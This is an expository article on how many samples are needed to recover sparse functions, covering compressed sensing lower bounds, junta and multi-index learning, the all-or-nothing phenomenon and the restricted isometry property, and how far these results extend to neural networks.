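# How many samples it takes to recover a sparse function, and how far the k log d bound applies to neural networks

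## What it means to recover a k-sparse function

Sparse recovery is the task of identifying an unknown vector or function from fewer measurements than it has parameters, assuming that only a few of the parameters matter. It comes up in medical imaging, where each reading takes scanner time, in genetics, where a few genes among thousands may account for a trait, and in machine learning, where a quantity may depend on a few of many recorded inputs. The central result is about sample complexity, the number of measurements or training examples that suffice for a stated accuracy with a stated probability. When only k of d candidate ingredients contribute, a number proportional to k log(d/k) is often enough, where log is the natural logarithm. It is harder to say how far this result applies to neural networks, partly because people use "sparse function" to mean several different things.

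### Linear equations with few nonzero unknowns

The simplest version is a system of linear equations. Let w be a list of d unknown numbers, and let each measurement return a known weighted sum of them. Then n measurements give

$$y = Aw,$$

where the matrix A has one row per measurement and one column per unknown. Ordinarily it takes n = d equations to determine w. With fewer, A sends some nonzero vectors h to zero, and if w fits the measurements then so does w + h. These vectors h fill a space of dimension at least d − n, so infinitely many answers fit.

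Suppose that at most k entries of w are nonzero. Such a vector is k-sparse, and the positions of its nonzero entries are its support. The difference between two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero entries. If A sends no nonzero vector of that kind to zero, two different k-sparse vectors cannot produce the same measurements, so w is the only k-sparse solution, as Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) show in *Compressive Sensing*. Infinitely many other vectors still fit the measurements, but none of them is k-sparse.

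Our running example has d = 10,000 and k = 10. Someone who already knew the support could typically solve for the ten nonzero entries with ten equations. Finding the support is the hard part. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 10,000, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need close to 10¹⁷ years. However, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries can find the answer efficiently, without going through the supports one by one. The number of measurements can also be far smaller than 10,000, because k log(d/k) is only about 69 here and a modest multiple of that can be enough.

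The modern theory dates from two papers published in journals in 2006. One of them, *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2004 preprint), began with a puzzle from medical imaging. Candes, Romberg and Tao simulated a scanner that records an image's Fourier transform (its decomposition into waves) along only 22 radial lines, with 512 samples on each. Setting the missing frequencies to zero gave a picture full of artefacts. They then chose, from all images that matched the samples, the one with the least total variation, which is roughly the summed change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This recovered the test image exactly. The test image was sparse in the sense that it consisted of a few uniform patches, so its brightness changed at few places. The other paper, Donoho's *Compressed Sensing*, gave the field its name. Donoho asked why anyone should acquire data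 in full when compression will discard most of it, and proved that a number of measurements of order k log d, all chosen before seeing the signal, does about as well as knowing its k most important coefficients.

### Four things that "sparse function" can mean

A k-sparse linear function has the form $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, where at most k of the weights are nonzero. Each example, an input x with its value f(x), gives one linear equation in the weights. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix A and the values are the entries of a vector y, recovering the function means solving y = Aw for a k-sparse w.

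**A function can be a sum of k members of a known dictionary**, which is a fixed list of d candidate functions $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_d$. Then $f(x) = \sum_j w_j\varphi_j(x)$ with at most k nonzero weights. The candidates might be waves of different frequencies, or products of inputs. With 142 inputs, there are 10,011 products of two different inputs, so a polynomial made of ten such products has k = 10 and d = 10,011, almost exactly the standing example. The theory only needs f to be linear in the unknown weights, so f can be strongly nonlinear in x. The matrix entry in row i and column j is now $\varphi_j(x_i)$, the j-th candidate evaluated at the i-th sample point. For sums of waves sampled at random points, Chou and colleagues give bounds that exceed k log(d/k) only by further logarithmic factors.

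**A k-junta.** The value of a k-junta depends on at most k of its d inputs, and the learner does not know which. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (LWE, or learning with errors, is a problem from cryptography), writes this as $f(x) = g(x_S)$, where S is the set of relevant inputs and g can be any function of them. So there are two unknowns, the set S and the rule g. For inputs and outputs that are all 0 or 1, Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, put the number of random examples needed to learn f, up to constant factors, at

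$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(2^k + \log\binom{d}{k}\right),$$

where ε is the error one will accept. The logarithm is the price of finding S, and for k much smaller than d it grows like k log(d/k). The term 2^k is the price of filling in g, which is a table with one row for each setting of k bits. In the standing example the logarithm is 77 and the table has 1,024 rows. If one only wants to find k inputs that account for f to within the error ε, and not the rule, Beretta and colleagues show that the 2^k shrinks to $\sqrt{2^k\log\binom{d}{k}}$, about 280 here. A junta therefore shares the mild dependence on d but not the mild dependence on k: at k = 20 the table alone has more than a million rows, far more than the 10,000 inputs. All of this counts examples only. The brute-force method goes through every candidate set S, and its running time grows like d raised to a multiple of k.

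**A function of k unknown directions.** In a multi-index function, $f(x) = g(Lx)$, where L is a matrix with k rows. The value depends on k weighted sums of the inputs, and every input may enter every sum. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) includes functions of a few halfspaces among its examples, such as a rule that outputs yes when several weighted sums all exceed their thresholds. A k-junta is the special case in which the directions are coordinate axes, but in general there is no finite list of directions to choose from. Describing k directions in d dimensions takes about dk numbers. For example, a linear function with 10,000 nonzero weights depends on only one direction but still has 10,000 unknowns. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, therefore expect a sample size of order dk/ε² even with unlimited computation.

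The sample size can again grow only logarithmically with d if the directions are themselves sparse. Bruna and Hsu describe an estimator for a single direction with at most k nonzero entries. It needs on the order of k log(2d/k) samples, provided that the slope of g does not average to zero over Gaussian inputs. The k log(d/k) bound requires a known list of candidates of which only a few are used, so low-dimensional structure alone is not enough.

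The counts below leave out constant factors and the dependence on accuracy, so they can be used to compare orders of magnitude but not to plan an experiment.

| Kind of function | Form | Order of the number of examples | d = 10,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, k nonzero weights | $\sum_j w_jx_j$ | k log(d/k) | 69 |
| k members of a dictionary | $\sum_j w_j\varphi_j(x)$ | k log(d/k), with extra logarithms for some dictionaries | 69 or somewhat more |
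| k-junta on bits | $g(x_S)$ | $2^k + \log\binom{d}{k}$ | 1,101 |
| k unknown directions | $g(Lx)$ | dk | 100,000 |

### Norms, noise and approximate sparsity

Three measures of a vector's size come up often in this subject. The l0 norm counts the nonzero entries, the l1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the l2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vector (3, 0, −4, 0), they are 2, 7 and 5. The l0 norm is still called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling a vector doesn't change its number of nonzero entries.

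The l1 norm matters because, among vectors of the same l2 length, it tends to be smaller for those concentrated on few entries. A vector of l2 length 1 has an l1 norm of 1 if it has a single nonzero entry, about 3.2 if it is spread evenly over ten entries, and 100 if it is spread evenly over 10,000. A computer can also minimise the l1 norm efficiently, unlike the l0 norm.

Real measurements contain errors, so the model becomes y = Aw + e, where e is an unknown noise vector. Real vectors are also seldom exactly sparse. The usual measure of how far w is from being k-sparse is $\sigma_k(w)_1$, the l1 distance from w to the nearest k-sparse vector, which equals the sum of the absolute values of all entries outside the k largest in magnitude. If the entries of w fall off like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, none of the 10,000 is zero, but the ten largest hold 94% of the l1 norm.

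"Recovery" then has to mean something weaker than an exact answer. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, supposed that the noise has l2 norm at most η and took as their estimate ŵ the vector of smallest l1 norm that fits the measurements to within η. For suitable matrices they proved

$$\|\hat w - w\|_2 \le C_1\,\eta + C_2\,\frac{\sigma_k(w)_1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

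with constants of about 12 and 9 for a matrix of reasonable quality. When the noise is zero and w is exactly k-sparse, both terms vanish and the recovery is exact. No method could do fundamentally better on the noise term, because even someone who knew the support in advance and fitted the k entries by least squares would have an error proportional to the noise.

### Guarantees for all vectors and for one vector

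Most matrices with good guarantees are random, so a guarantee can be uniform or non-uniform. Under a uniform guarantee, a single draw of A works for every k-sparse vector with high probability. Under a non-uniform guarantee, the vector is fixed before A is drawn, and the draw works for that vector with high probability. *A note on reductions between compressed sensing guarantees* (2016) gives the shorter names "for all" and "for each".

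Under a non-uniform guarantee, the matrices that fail can differ from vector to vector, so it is possible that no single matrix recovers every sparse vector, as *Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) points out. This weaker guarantee can require fewer measurements. For randomly chosen Fourier samples, Chou and colleagues give roughly k log³ d measurements for the uniform guarantee and k log d for a fixed vector. At d = 10,000, the first is about 85 times the second, ignoring constants.

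The choice between them depends on the use. A manufacturer who builds one scanner for thousands of patients wants the uniform kind. A statistician with one data set and one unknown to recover can make do with the other. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that, for a specific vector, a finer analysis can predict the exact asymptotic number of measurements needed.

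### Designed measurements and given examples

In compressed sensing, the engineer can choose some of the measurement matrix A, but rarely all of it, because the physics of a scanner or radar fixes much of its structure. Bandeira and colleagues describe Gaussian random matrices as a benchmark that plays only a marginal role in practice. Still, the engineer can usually randomise something, such as the position of an antenna or the choice of frequencies.

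A learner working from data has much less control. In the gene expression example from *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), the matrix contains the activity of d genes in n test subjects, and researchers can't directly control its properties by choosing whom to enrol. Beretta and colleagues give a starker medical example, in which nobody can invent a patient with a convenient record and look up whether that patient has the disease.

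If two genes rise and fall in exact proportion in every subject, their columns in A are proportional, and no algorithm can tell from these data which gene carries the weight. An engineer choosing A would avoid such a matrix, but a geneticist may have to work with it. To apply their results to given data, theorists often treat the examples as independent random draws from a population, which *Statistical Estimation* (2014) offers as one justification for studying random matrices. The results then apply to the extent that the population resembles the assumed distribution. Strongly correlated inputs are the most common reason it doesn't.

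### Neural networks and their many perfect fits

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes into the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. In a fully connected network, every neuron in a layer receives every entry of the layer's input. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in the first layer, that layer alone has ten million weights.

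Training means choosing the weights and biases so that the outputs match the examples. A loss function, such as the average squared difference between output and correct value, measures the mismatch. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Large networks use stochastic gradient descent, which needs much less computation per step because each step uses only a small random batch of the examples.

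Training usually starts from random weights, each drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, often a Gaussian. If all the neurons in a layer started as identical copies, they would receive the same gradient and stay identical, so a layer of 1,000 could compute no more than a single neuron. Random initialization also treats all inputs alike, so before training nothing in the network distinguishes the ten inputs that matter from the other 9,990.

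A network usually has far more parameters than examples, like the linear system with too few equations. Each example imposes one condition, so 500 examples leave ten million weights almost entirely undetermined. In the linear case, 500 independent equations in 10,000 unknowns leave a family of perfect fits with exactly 9,500 dimensions. Many of these fits predict badly on new inputs, but all have zero loss, so the training algorithm and its starting point determine which one training finds. For a plain linear model, Chou and colleagues prove that gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, ends at the perfect fit closest in l2 distance to where it began. Starting from zero, it finds the fit with the smallest l2 norm, which generally spreads its weight over all 10,000 inputs instead of the ten that matter.

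## Why about k log(d/k) measurements are needed

The figure of 69 measurements in the running example comes from counting the possible supports. The measurements must together carry enough information to identify the correct support, and the number of possible supports determines how much information that takes.

### Counting the supports

The number of ways to choose k positions out of d is

$$\binom{d}{k} = \frac{d(d-1)\cdots(d-k+1)}{k!}.$$

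The numerator is at most $d^k$. The denominator is at least $(k/e)^k$, because the series for $e^k$ contains the term $k^k/k!$, which therefore cannot exceed $e^k$. For a bound in the other direction, write the binomial coefficient as a product of k fractions $(d-i)/(k-i)$, each of which is at least d/k. Together these give

$$\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)^k \le \binom{d}{k} \le \left(\frac{ed}{k}\right)^k, \qquad k\log\frac{d}{k} \le \log\binom{d}{k} \le k\log\frac{d}{k} + k.$$

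In the running example, the two bounds on the logarithm are 69 and 79, and the true value is 77. In base 2, identifying one of the 2.7 × 10³³ supports takes about 111 bits, or 111 yes-or-no questions that each halve the list of remaining supports. If each measurement could supply only one bit, any method would need at least 111 measurements. The number of bits grows slowly with d because d appears inside a logarithm. Raising d from 10,000 to a million increases it only from 111 to 178.

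### Exact measurements need no logarithm

The bit count limits the number of measurements only if each measurement carries a limited number of bits. An exact real number has infinitely many digits. However large d is, 2k exact measurements can identify every k-sparse vector, which is 20 measurements in the running example.

As explained above, A gives different measurements for different k-sparse vectors if it sends no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero, which means that every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. Chou and colleagues show that this condition is also necessary. If some 2k columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero, and the weights form a nonzero vector h with Ah = 0. We can split the nonzero entries of h into two groups of at most k, so that h = u − v with u and v both k-sparse. Then Au = Av, so u and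 v are different vectors with the same measurements. A matrix with fewer than 2k rows can't have 2k independent columns, so at least 2k measurements are needed.

One matrix with exactly 2k rows and this property has the powers $1, t_j, t_j^2, \dots, t_j^{2k-1}$ in column j, where $t_1, \dots, t_d$ are distinct numbers. Any 2k of its columns form a Vandermonde matrix, whose determinant is not zero because it is a product of differences between distinct $t_j$.

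This matrix is useless in practice because any realistic measurement error makes some very different sparse vectors indistinguishable. With $t_j = j/10{,}000$, we can weight twenty neighbouring columns by the binomial coefficients of 19 with alternating signs (1, −19, 171 and so on). The positive weights form one 10-sparse vector, and the negative weights, with their signs flipped, form another. The two vectors have no nonzero positions in common, and their entries run as high as 92,378. Yet their first 19 measurements agree exactly, and their last differ by about 10⁻⁵⁹.

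If the nonzero entries are all known to equal 1, even a single exact measurement is enough, as Gamarnik and Zadik (2017) note in *High-Dimensional Regression with Binary Coefficients. Estimating Squared Error and the Phase Transition*. If the row of A consists of independent Gaussian numbers, every support gives a different sum with probability one. However, nearly all of the 2.7 × 10³³ sums fall in an interval about 20 units wide, so the measurement must be accurate to more than 30 decimal places to identify the right one. The logarithm in k log(d/k) is needed to tolerate errors, whether from noise or from small entries outside the support.

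### Well-separated vectors and a stable decoder

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that no linear scheme can avoid this price. They didn't need measurement noise for the proof, because approximate sparsity causes the same trouble. Their condition is on the decoder, the procedure that turns the measurements Aw into an estimate ŵ. For some constant C and every vector w, it must satisfy

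$$\|\hat w - w\|_1 \le C\,\sigma_k(w)_1,$$

so the error may be at most C times the l1 norm of whatever lies outside the k largest entries.

The argument starts from a large set Y of k-sparse vectors, each with k ones and zeros elsewhere, such that any two differ in at least k positions. One can build such a set greedily by choosing a support, discarding every support that shares half or more of its positions, and repeating with those that remain. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010), in *The Gelfand widths of ℓp-balls for 0&lt;p≤1*, show that this produces at least $(d/4k)^{k/2}$ supports. In the running example that is 250⁵, or nearly 10¹². Requiring this separation halves the exponent, which reduces the logarithm by only a constant factor.

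Now surround each vector y in Y with a ball of small disturbances, meaning all vectors y + z in which z has l1 norm at most γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C). Two points from different balls can't have the same measurements. Suppose y + z and y′ + z′ did. The decoder would return the same ŵ for both. Since y is k-sparse, what lies outside the k largest entries of y + z has l1 norm at most γk. So ŵ is within Cγk of y + z, and within (1 + C)γk of y. The same holds for y′. The distance between y and y′ would then be at most

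$$2(1+C)\gamma k = \frac{2+2C}{3+2C}\,k < k,$$

but any two members of Y are at least k apart.

The last step compares volumes. The matrix maps all the balls into a space with only n dimensions, one for each measurement, and their images there may not overlap. Every y has l1 norm k, so all the balls lie inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)k around zero. The images of the small balls and of the large one have the same shape, and volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius. The large image therefore has room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^n = (4+2C)^n$ small ones, which gives

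$$n \ge \frac{\log|Y|}{\log(4+2C)}.$$

For constant C, the right-hand side is of order k log(d/k). With C = 2, each extra measurement lets the decoder tell apart at most 8 times as many vectors, a gain of at most 3 bits.

The constants in this bound are loose. In the running example with C = 2, it gives only 14 measurements, fewer than the 2k = 20 that exact recovery needs. For larger d, the logarithm makes the bound exceed 2k. With k = 10 and d equal to a billion, for example, the bound is 41.

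Accepting a less accurate answer doesn't reduce the number of measurements much. *Nearly-optimal bounds for sparse recovery in generic norms* (2015) gives the general form log|Y|/log K for an approximation factor K, so squaring the permitted factor only halves the bound. Requiring an answer close to the best possible can take many more measurements. If the output must be k-sparse and its l1 error at most 1 + ε times the minimum, *(1+eps)-approximate Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that at least order (k/ε) log(1/ε) measurements are needed, before counting any dependence on d.

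### The bound for a single fixed vector

The volume argument applies to uniform guarantees, where one matrix must work for every vector. A non-uniform guarantee is weaker, so it might have needed fewer than order k log(d/k) measurements. Do Ba and colleagues show that the obvious way to extend the proof to this case fails. If the disturbance z is a random point of its ball instead of the worst one, order k measurements are enough. A random point of a high-dimensional l1 ball has tiny entries almost everywhere, so its l2 length is very small and it hardly affects Gaussian measurements.

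The proof uses a game between two players. Alice holds a long string of bits. Bob has to determine the value of one bit and already knows all the bits after it. Alice may send him a single message, but she doesn't know which bit he needs. By a known theorem, Bob can succeed with probability 2/3 only if the message's length is at least proportional to the string's.

Alice can use sparse recovery to write her message. She cuts the string into about log d blocks and uses each block to select a vector $x_j$ from the well-separated set. Then she adds these up on very different scales,

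$$x = Dx_1 + D^2x_2 + D^3x_3 + \dots, \qquad D = 2C+3,$$

and sends the measurements Ax, rounded to order log d bits each. Bob subtracts the large terms, which he can reconstruct from the bits he knows. The largest remaining term outweighs all the smaller ones together, so a stable decoder can identify it, and with it the bit Bob wants. The message has about n log d bits and has to convey about log d blocks of k log(d/k) bits each. Dividing by log d leaves n of order k log(d/k). As the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) point out, this limit applies even to a decoder with unlimited computing power.

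### The same bound from geometry

An older route to the bound uses the Gelfand width of a set K. This is the length of the longest vector in K that a matrix with n rows still sends to zero, when one chooses the matrix to make that length as small as possible:

$$d^n(K) = \min_{A}\ \max\{\|v\|_2 : v \in K,\ Av = 0\}.$$

If K contains both v and −v, and Av = 0, the two vectors give identical measurements, so any decoder's output is at least $\|v\|_2$ away from one of them. The width is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error of any matrix and decoder.

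Let K be the set of vectors with l1 norm at most 1. As Foucart and colleagues recount, Garnaev and Gluskin proved in the 1980s that the width of K is at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log(ed/n)/n}$, as long as this quantity is below 1. Without noise, the guarantee of Candes, Romberg and Tao bounds the error on K by a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$. Both results can hold only if n is at least of order k log(ed/n), which implies that n is at least of order k log(d/k). So the bound was implicit in work on geometry some twenty years before compressed sensing. Foucart and colleagues also extended the width estimate to sets of more nearly sparse vectors, closing a gap in Donoho's 2006 proof.

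### How much a noisy measurement can carry

With random noise, we can calculate the limit per measurement exactly. Let the entries of A be independent standard Gaussians, let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ², and let the k nonzero entries of w all equal 1, so that recovering w means finding its support. Each measurement is then a sum of k standard Gaussians, which has variance k, plus noise with variance σ², so the signal-to-noise ratio is k/σ².

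The information in a measurement is the entropy of its value minus the entropy due to the noise alone. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, half the logarithm of 2πe times the variance. So a measurement carries at most

$$\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e(k+\sigma^2)\big) - \tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e\sigma^2\big) = \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{k}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

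This is the capacity of a Gaussian communication channel, with the support as the message. Dividing the information needed, about k log(d/k), by the most that one measurement can carry gives

$$n^* = \frac{2k\log(d/k)}{\log(1+k/\sigma^2)}.$$

The formula is asymptotic, so the values below for the running example are only indicative.

| Signal-to-noise ratio k/σ² | Most bits per measurement | n* for d = 10,000, k = 10 |
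|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1,450 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 199 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 58 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

When noise dominates, n* is close to 2σ² log(d/k), so doubling the noise variance doubles n*. When the signal dominates, reducing the noise has less effect. Cutting the noise variance by a factor of a thousand, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1,000 to a million, only halves n*. In the last row, n* is below 2k because the nonzero entries are known in advance to equal 1.

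Real data sets often mix precise measurements with noisy ones. *Price of Quality* (Chaabouni and Gamarnik, 2026) gives a condition on the number of each that is sufficient for recovery, though probably not the sharpest possible. Under this condition, one precise measurement is worth at most two noisy ones if the decoder doesn't know which measurements are precise. If the decoder does know, there is no limit to how many noisy measurements one precise measurement can be worth.

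The signal can also be weak because each measurement involves only some of the entries of w. Suppose a row of A has about r nonzero entries instead of d. It then meets the support in about rk/d positions, and the signal variance falls from k to rk/d. For constant noise and large rk/d, Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2025), in *The Price of Sparsity*, found that

$$\frac{2k\log(d/k)}{\log(rk/d)}$$

measurements are enough to recover all but a small fraction of the support. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, rows that touch only 1% of the entries require twice as many measurements as full rows, but each one takes about a hundredth of the arithmetic.

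### All or nothing

In this model, someone with 90% of n* measurements can recover almost none of the support. Gamarnik and Zadik studied the vector of k ones with the smallest squared error on the data, which can be found by trying every support. They found a threshold of 2k log d / log(1 + 2k/σ²) measurements, above which this best fit shares nearly all its positions with the true w and below which it shares almost none. Below the threshold, some wrong vectors fit the data better than w does.

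That left open whether some other method could recover part of the support. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved that none can. This impossibility result assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a large enough constant and that k grows more slowly than √d, by at least a small power of d. With fewer than (1 − ε)n* measurements, no estimator finds any fixed fraction of the support, and no test can tell the data from pure noise. With more than (1 + ε)n*, the best fit recovers all but a vanishing fraction of the support, and this recovery result requires only that k be much smaller than d.

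The information bound explains why the error stays near k until about n* measurements. Suppose that after n measurements the best estimate of w has mean squared error $M_n$. The part of the next measurement that can't be predicted from the earlier ones has variance about $M_n$ plus that of the noise, so the new information is at most $\tfrac12\log(1+M_n/\sigma^2)$. With no data, the error is about k and this limit equals the full capacity of a measurement. Recovery succeeds at about n*, but that many measurements provide enough information only if each contributes its full capacity, so the error must stay near k until then. If half the support could be located early on, the later measurements would add less information and the total would fall short.

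The early measurements do rule out candidates. In the running example, half of the 111 bits would cut the 2.7 × 10³³ possible supports to about 5 × 10¹⁶. However, the remaining supports have so little in common that they don't favour any particular position. The jump in error is this extreme only when k is a vanishing fraction of d. If k is a fixed fraction of d, the error can still drop suddenly, but it starts out better than guessing and ends above zero.

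Reaching n* takes a brute-force search, while the efficient methods known for this model need roughly 2k log d measurements. In the running example with noise variance 1, n* is 58 and the efficient methods need about 195. Gamarnik and Zadik proved that, for part of the range below the efficient threshold, every vector with a good fit shares either a large part of its support with w or only a small part. An algorithm that improves its guess step by step would have to pass through much worse fits to get from a small overlap to a large one. They conjecture that this gap makes the problem hard, but nobody has shown that it rules out every fast algorithm.

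### When fewer measurements are enough

Low noise reduces the number of measurements needed because each one provides more information. Known structure in the support also reduces it, because there are fewer possible supports to distinguish. For example, the wavelet coefficients of an image form a tree in which large coefficients tend to sit below other large ones, so the support is roughly a connected piece containing the root. A binary tree of any size has fewer than 4ᵏ such pieces with k nodes, so the counting bound falls from order k log(d/k) to order k. For k = 10 there are 16,796 pieces, and specifying one takes 14 bits instead of the 111 needed without this structure. *Phase Transitions with Structured Sparsity* (2024) uses a count of this kind to derive recovery thresholds for tree-like signals.

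Other kinds of structure barely help. Suppose the 10,000 positions come in ten blocks of 1,000 and each block contains exactly one nonzero entry. There are still 10³⁰ possible supports, so identifying one takes about 100 bits.

A device that can inspect the whole vector before deciding what to record doesn't need the logarithmic factor either, because it can store the positions and values of the k largest entries, which is 2k numbers. According to Do Ba and colleagues, linear measurement inherently requires more numbers than this kind of compression. In many applications, though, nobody can inspect the whole vector, and only linear measurements are available.

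The counting argument also works for structure other than sparsity. In *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models*, Kamath, Karmalkar and Price (2019) considered signals near the outputs of a function G that turns k numbers into d, such as a neural network that generates images. Let L be the largest factor by which G can stretch distances, r the radius of the ball from which its inputs come, and δ the permitted extra error. For the worst such G, any method needs order k log(Lr/δ) measurements, up to a maximum of order d. The proof again relies on there being many well-separated signals among G's possible outputs. They also built a ReLU network with 2k inputs and two hidden layers whose outputs include every k-sparse vector. A method that recovers the outputs of arbitrary networks of this size would also recover sparse vectors, so the k log(d/k) bound applies to it.

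## The restricted isometry property: which measurements preserve sparse vectors

The lower bounds above leave open whether any matrix with about k log(d/k) rows tolerates errors. The Vandermonde matrix does not, because it shrinks the distance between the two 10-sparse vectors of the earlier example by a factor of about 10⁶⁴, so a tiny measurement error makes them indistinguishable. To avoid this, a matrix must keep sparse vectors roughly as far apart after measurement as they were before. Candès and Tao formally defined this requirement in 2005 as the restricted isometry property.

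### The definition

A matrix A has the restricted isometry property (RIP) of order k with constant δ if every k-sparse vector z satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Az\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|_2^2.$$

The smallest δ for which this is true is the restricted isometry constant of A, written $\delta_k$. If $\delta_k = 0.1$, multiplying a k-sparse vector by A changes its squared length by at most 10%.

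The order that matters for recovering k-sparse vectors is 2k. If u and v are k-sparse, then u − v is 2k-sparse, so

$$\|Au - Av\|_2^2 \ge (1-\delta_{2k})\|u-v\|_2^2.$$

When $\delta_{2k} < 1$ and u ≠ v, the right-hand side is positive, so u and v have different measurements. The inequality also limits the error from noise. If u and v both fit the measurements to within η, they are at most $2\eta/\sqrt{1-\delta_{2k}}$ apart, which is about 2.8η for $\delta_{2k} = 1/2$. If $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$, l1 minimisation is also guaranteed to find every k-sparse vector, as the next section explains.

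We can also state the RIP in terms of the columns of A. For any k columns, let $A_S$ be the matrix they form and $A_S^TA_S$ its Gram matrix, the table of the columns' inner products. The RIP holds exactly when, for every choice of k columns, all eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Any k columns are therefore nearly orthonormal, although all d columns together cannot be, since there are more columns than rows.

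### Why random Gaussian matrices have the property

Let the entries of A be independent standard Gaussians, and divide the matrix by √n so that lengths come out right on average. Chou and colleagues state that, for an absolute constant C, the matrix A/√n then has RIP constant at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε once

$$n \ge \frac{C}{\delta^2}\left(k\log\frac{ed}{k} + \log\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

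The proof starts from one vector, extends the result to all vectors on one support, and then counts supports.

Fix a vector z of length 1. Each entry of Az is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians whose squared weights add up to 1, so it is itself a standard Gaussian. The squared length of Az/√n is therefore the average of n independent squared Gaussians. Its mean is 1, and large deviations are exponentially rare:

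$$\Pr\left(\left|\tfrac1n\|Az\|_2^2 - 1\right| > t\right) \le 2e^{-nt^2/8} \qquad (0<t<1).$$

With 1,000 measurements, the chance that the squared length is off by more than half is below 10⁻¹³.

Next, fix a support S of size k. There are infinitely many unit vectors on S, but a finite set of them is enough. Choose as many as possible that are all at least 1/4 apart. Balls of radius 1/8 around these points don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 9/8, so by comparing volumes, there are at most $9^k$ points. The points form a net, meaning that every unit vector on S lies within 1/4 of one of them, since otherwise we could have added it.

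Control at the points of the net extends to all vectors on S. Let $M = A_S^TA_S/n - I$, so that $z^TMz$ is the error in the squared length of z, and let ‖M‖ be the largest such error in absolute value. Suppose that z attains it, and let y be the nearest net point. Then

$$|z^TMz - y^TMy| = |z^TM(z-y) + (z-y)^TMy| \le \tfrac14\|M\| + \tfrac14\|M\|.$$

So the error at y is at least half of ‖M‖. If the error is at most δ/2 at every point of the net, it is at most δ everywhere on the support.

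There are at most $(ed/k)^k$ supports with $9^k$ net points each. The probability that at least one of these points has an error above δ/2 is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

$$\left(\frac{ed}{k}\right)^k 9^k \cdot 2e^{-n\delta^2/32}.$$

This falls below ε when

$$n \ge \frac{32}{\delta^2}\left(k\log\frac{ed}{k} + k\log 9 + \log\frac2\varepsilon\right).$$

The term k log 9 comes from the net, which has up to 9^k directions to check for each k-dimensional support. If we knew the support in advance, this would be the main term, and n would grow in proportion to k without depending on d. The term k log(ed/k) comes from adding up the failure probabilities over all supports, and it is the only term that depends on d.

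The proof uses the Gaussian distribution only in the bound for a single vector. Chou and colleagues note that the theorem therefore extends to matrix entries from other distributions with similarly light tails, including random signs. The bound also holds when z is not sparse, since sparsity only limits how many points need checking, so the same proof works for other sets of vectors that a small net can cover.

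### The sharp constant for Gaussian matrices

The constant 32 is too crude for practical use. In the running example, recovery needs the RIP of order 20. With δ = 1/√2 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,400 measurements, more than the 10,000 unknowns.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact threshold when k stays fixed and d grows. A Gaussian matrix has $\delta_k \le \delta$ with probability approaching 1 if n exceeds

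$$\frac{2k\log d}{\delta - \log(1+\delta)}$$

by any fixed percentage, and with probability approaching 0 if n falls short by any fixed percentage. The union bound over supports explains the formula. The probability that one fixed vector's squared length grows by a factor 1 + δ is roughly $e^{-n(\delta-\log(1+\delta))/2}$, and there are about $d^k$ supports. The two balance at the threshold. The net contributes a factor that doesn't grow with d, so it drops out. Shrinking by the same amount is rarer than stretching, so it doesn't affect the result.

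For order 2k and δ = 1/√2, the threshold is about 23.2 k log d, or about 2,100 measurements in the running example. The formula is a limit for large d, so it is only a rough guide at d = 10,000. Even so, 2,100 is about ten times the 195 measurements that efficient methods need in the noisy model of the previous section. The RIP covers the worst sparse vector and the worst set of columns, and a typical vector is much easier to recover.

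A smaller δ requires more measurements, whether or not the matrix is random. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a matrix with sufficiently many more columns than rows can have $\delta_k \le \delta$ only if n is at least a constant times k/δ². Cutting δ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises this lower bound a hundredfold.

### Sampling a sparse function at random points

The same question arises when each measurement is the value of an unknown function $f = \sum_j w_j\varphi_j$ at a random point. The point $x_i$ determines every entry $\varphi_j(x_i)$ in row $i$ of the matrix, so the entries in a row are no longer independent.

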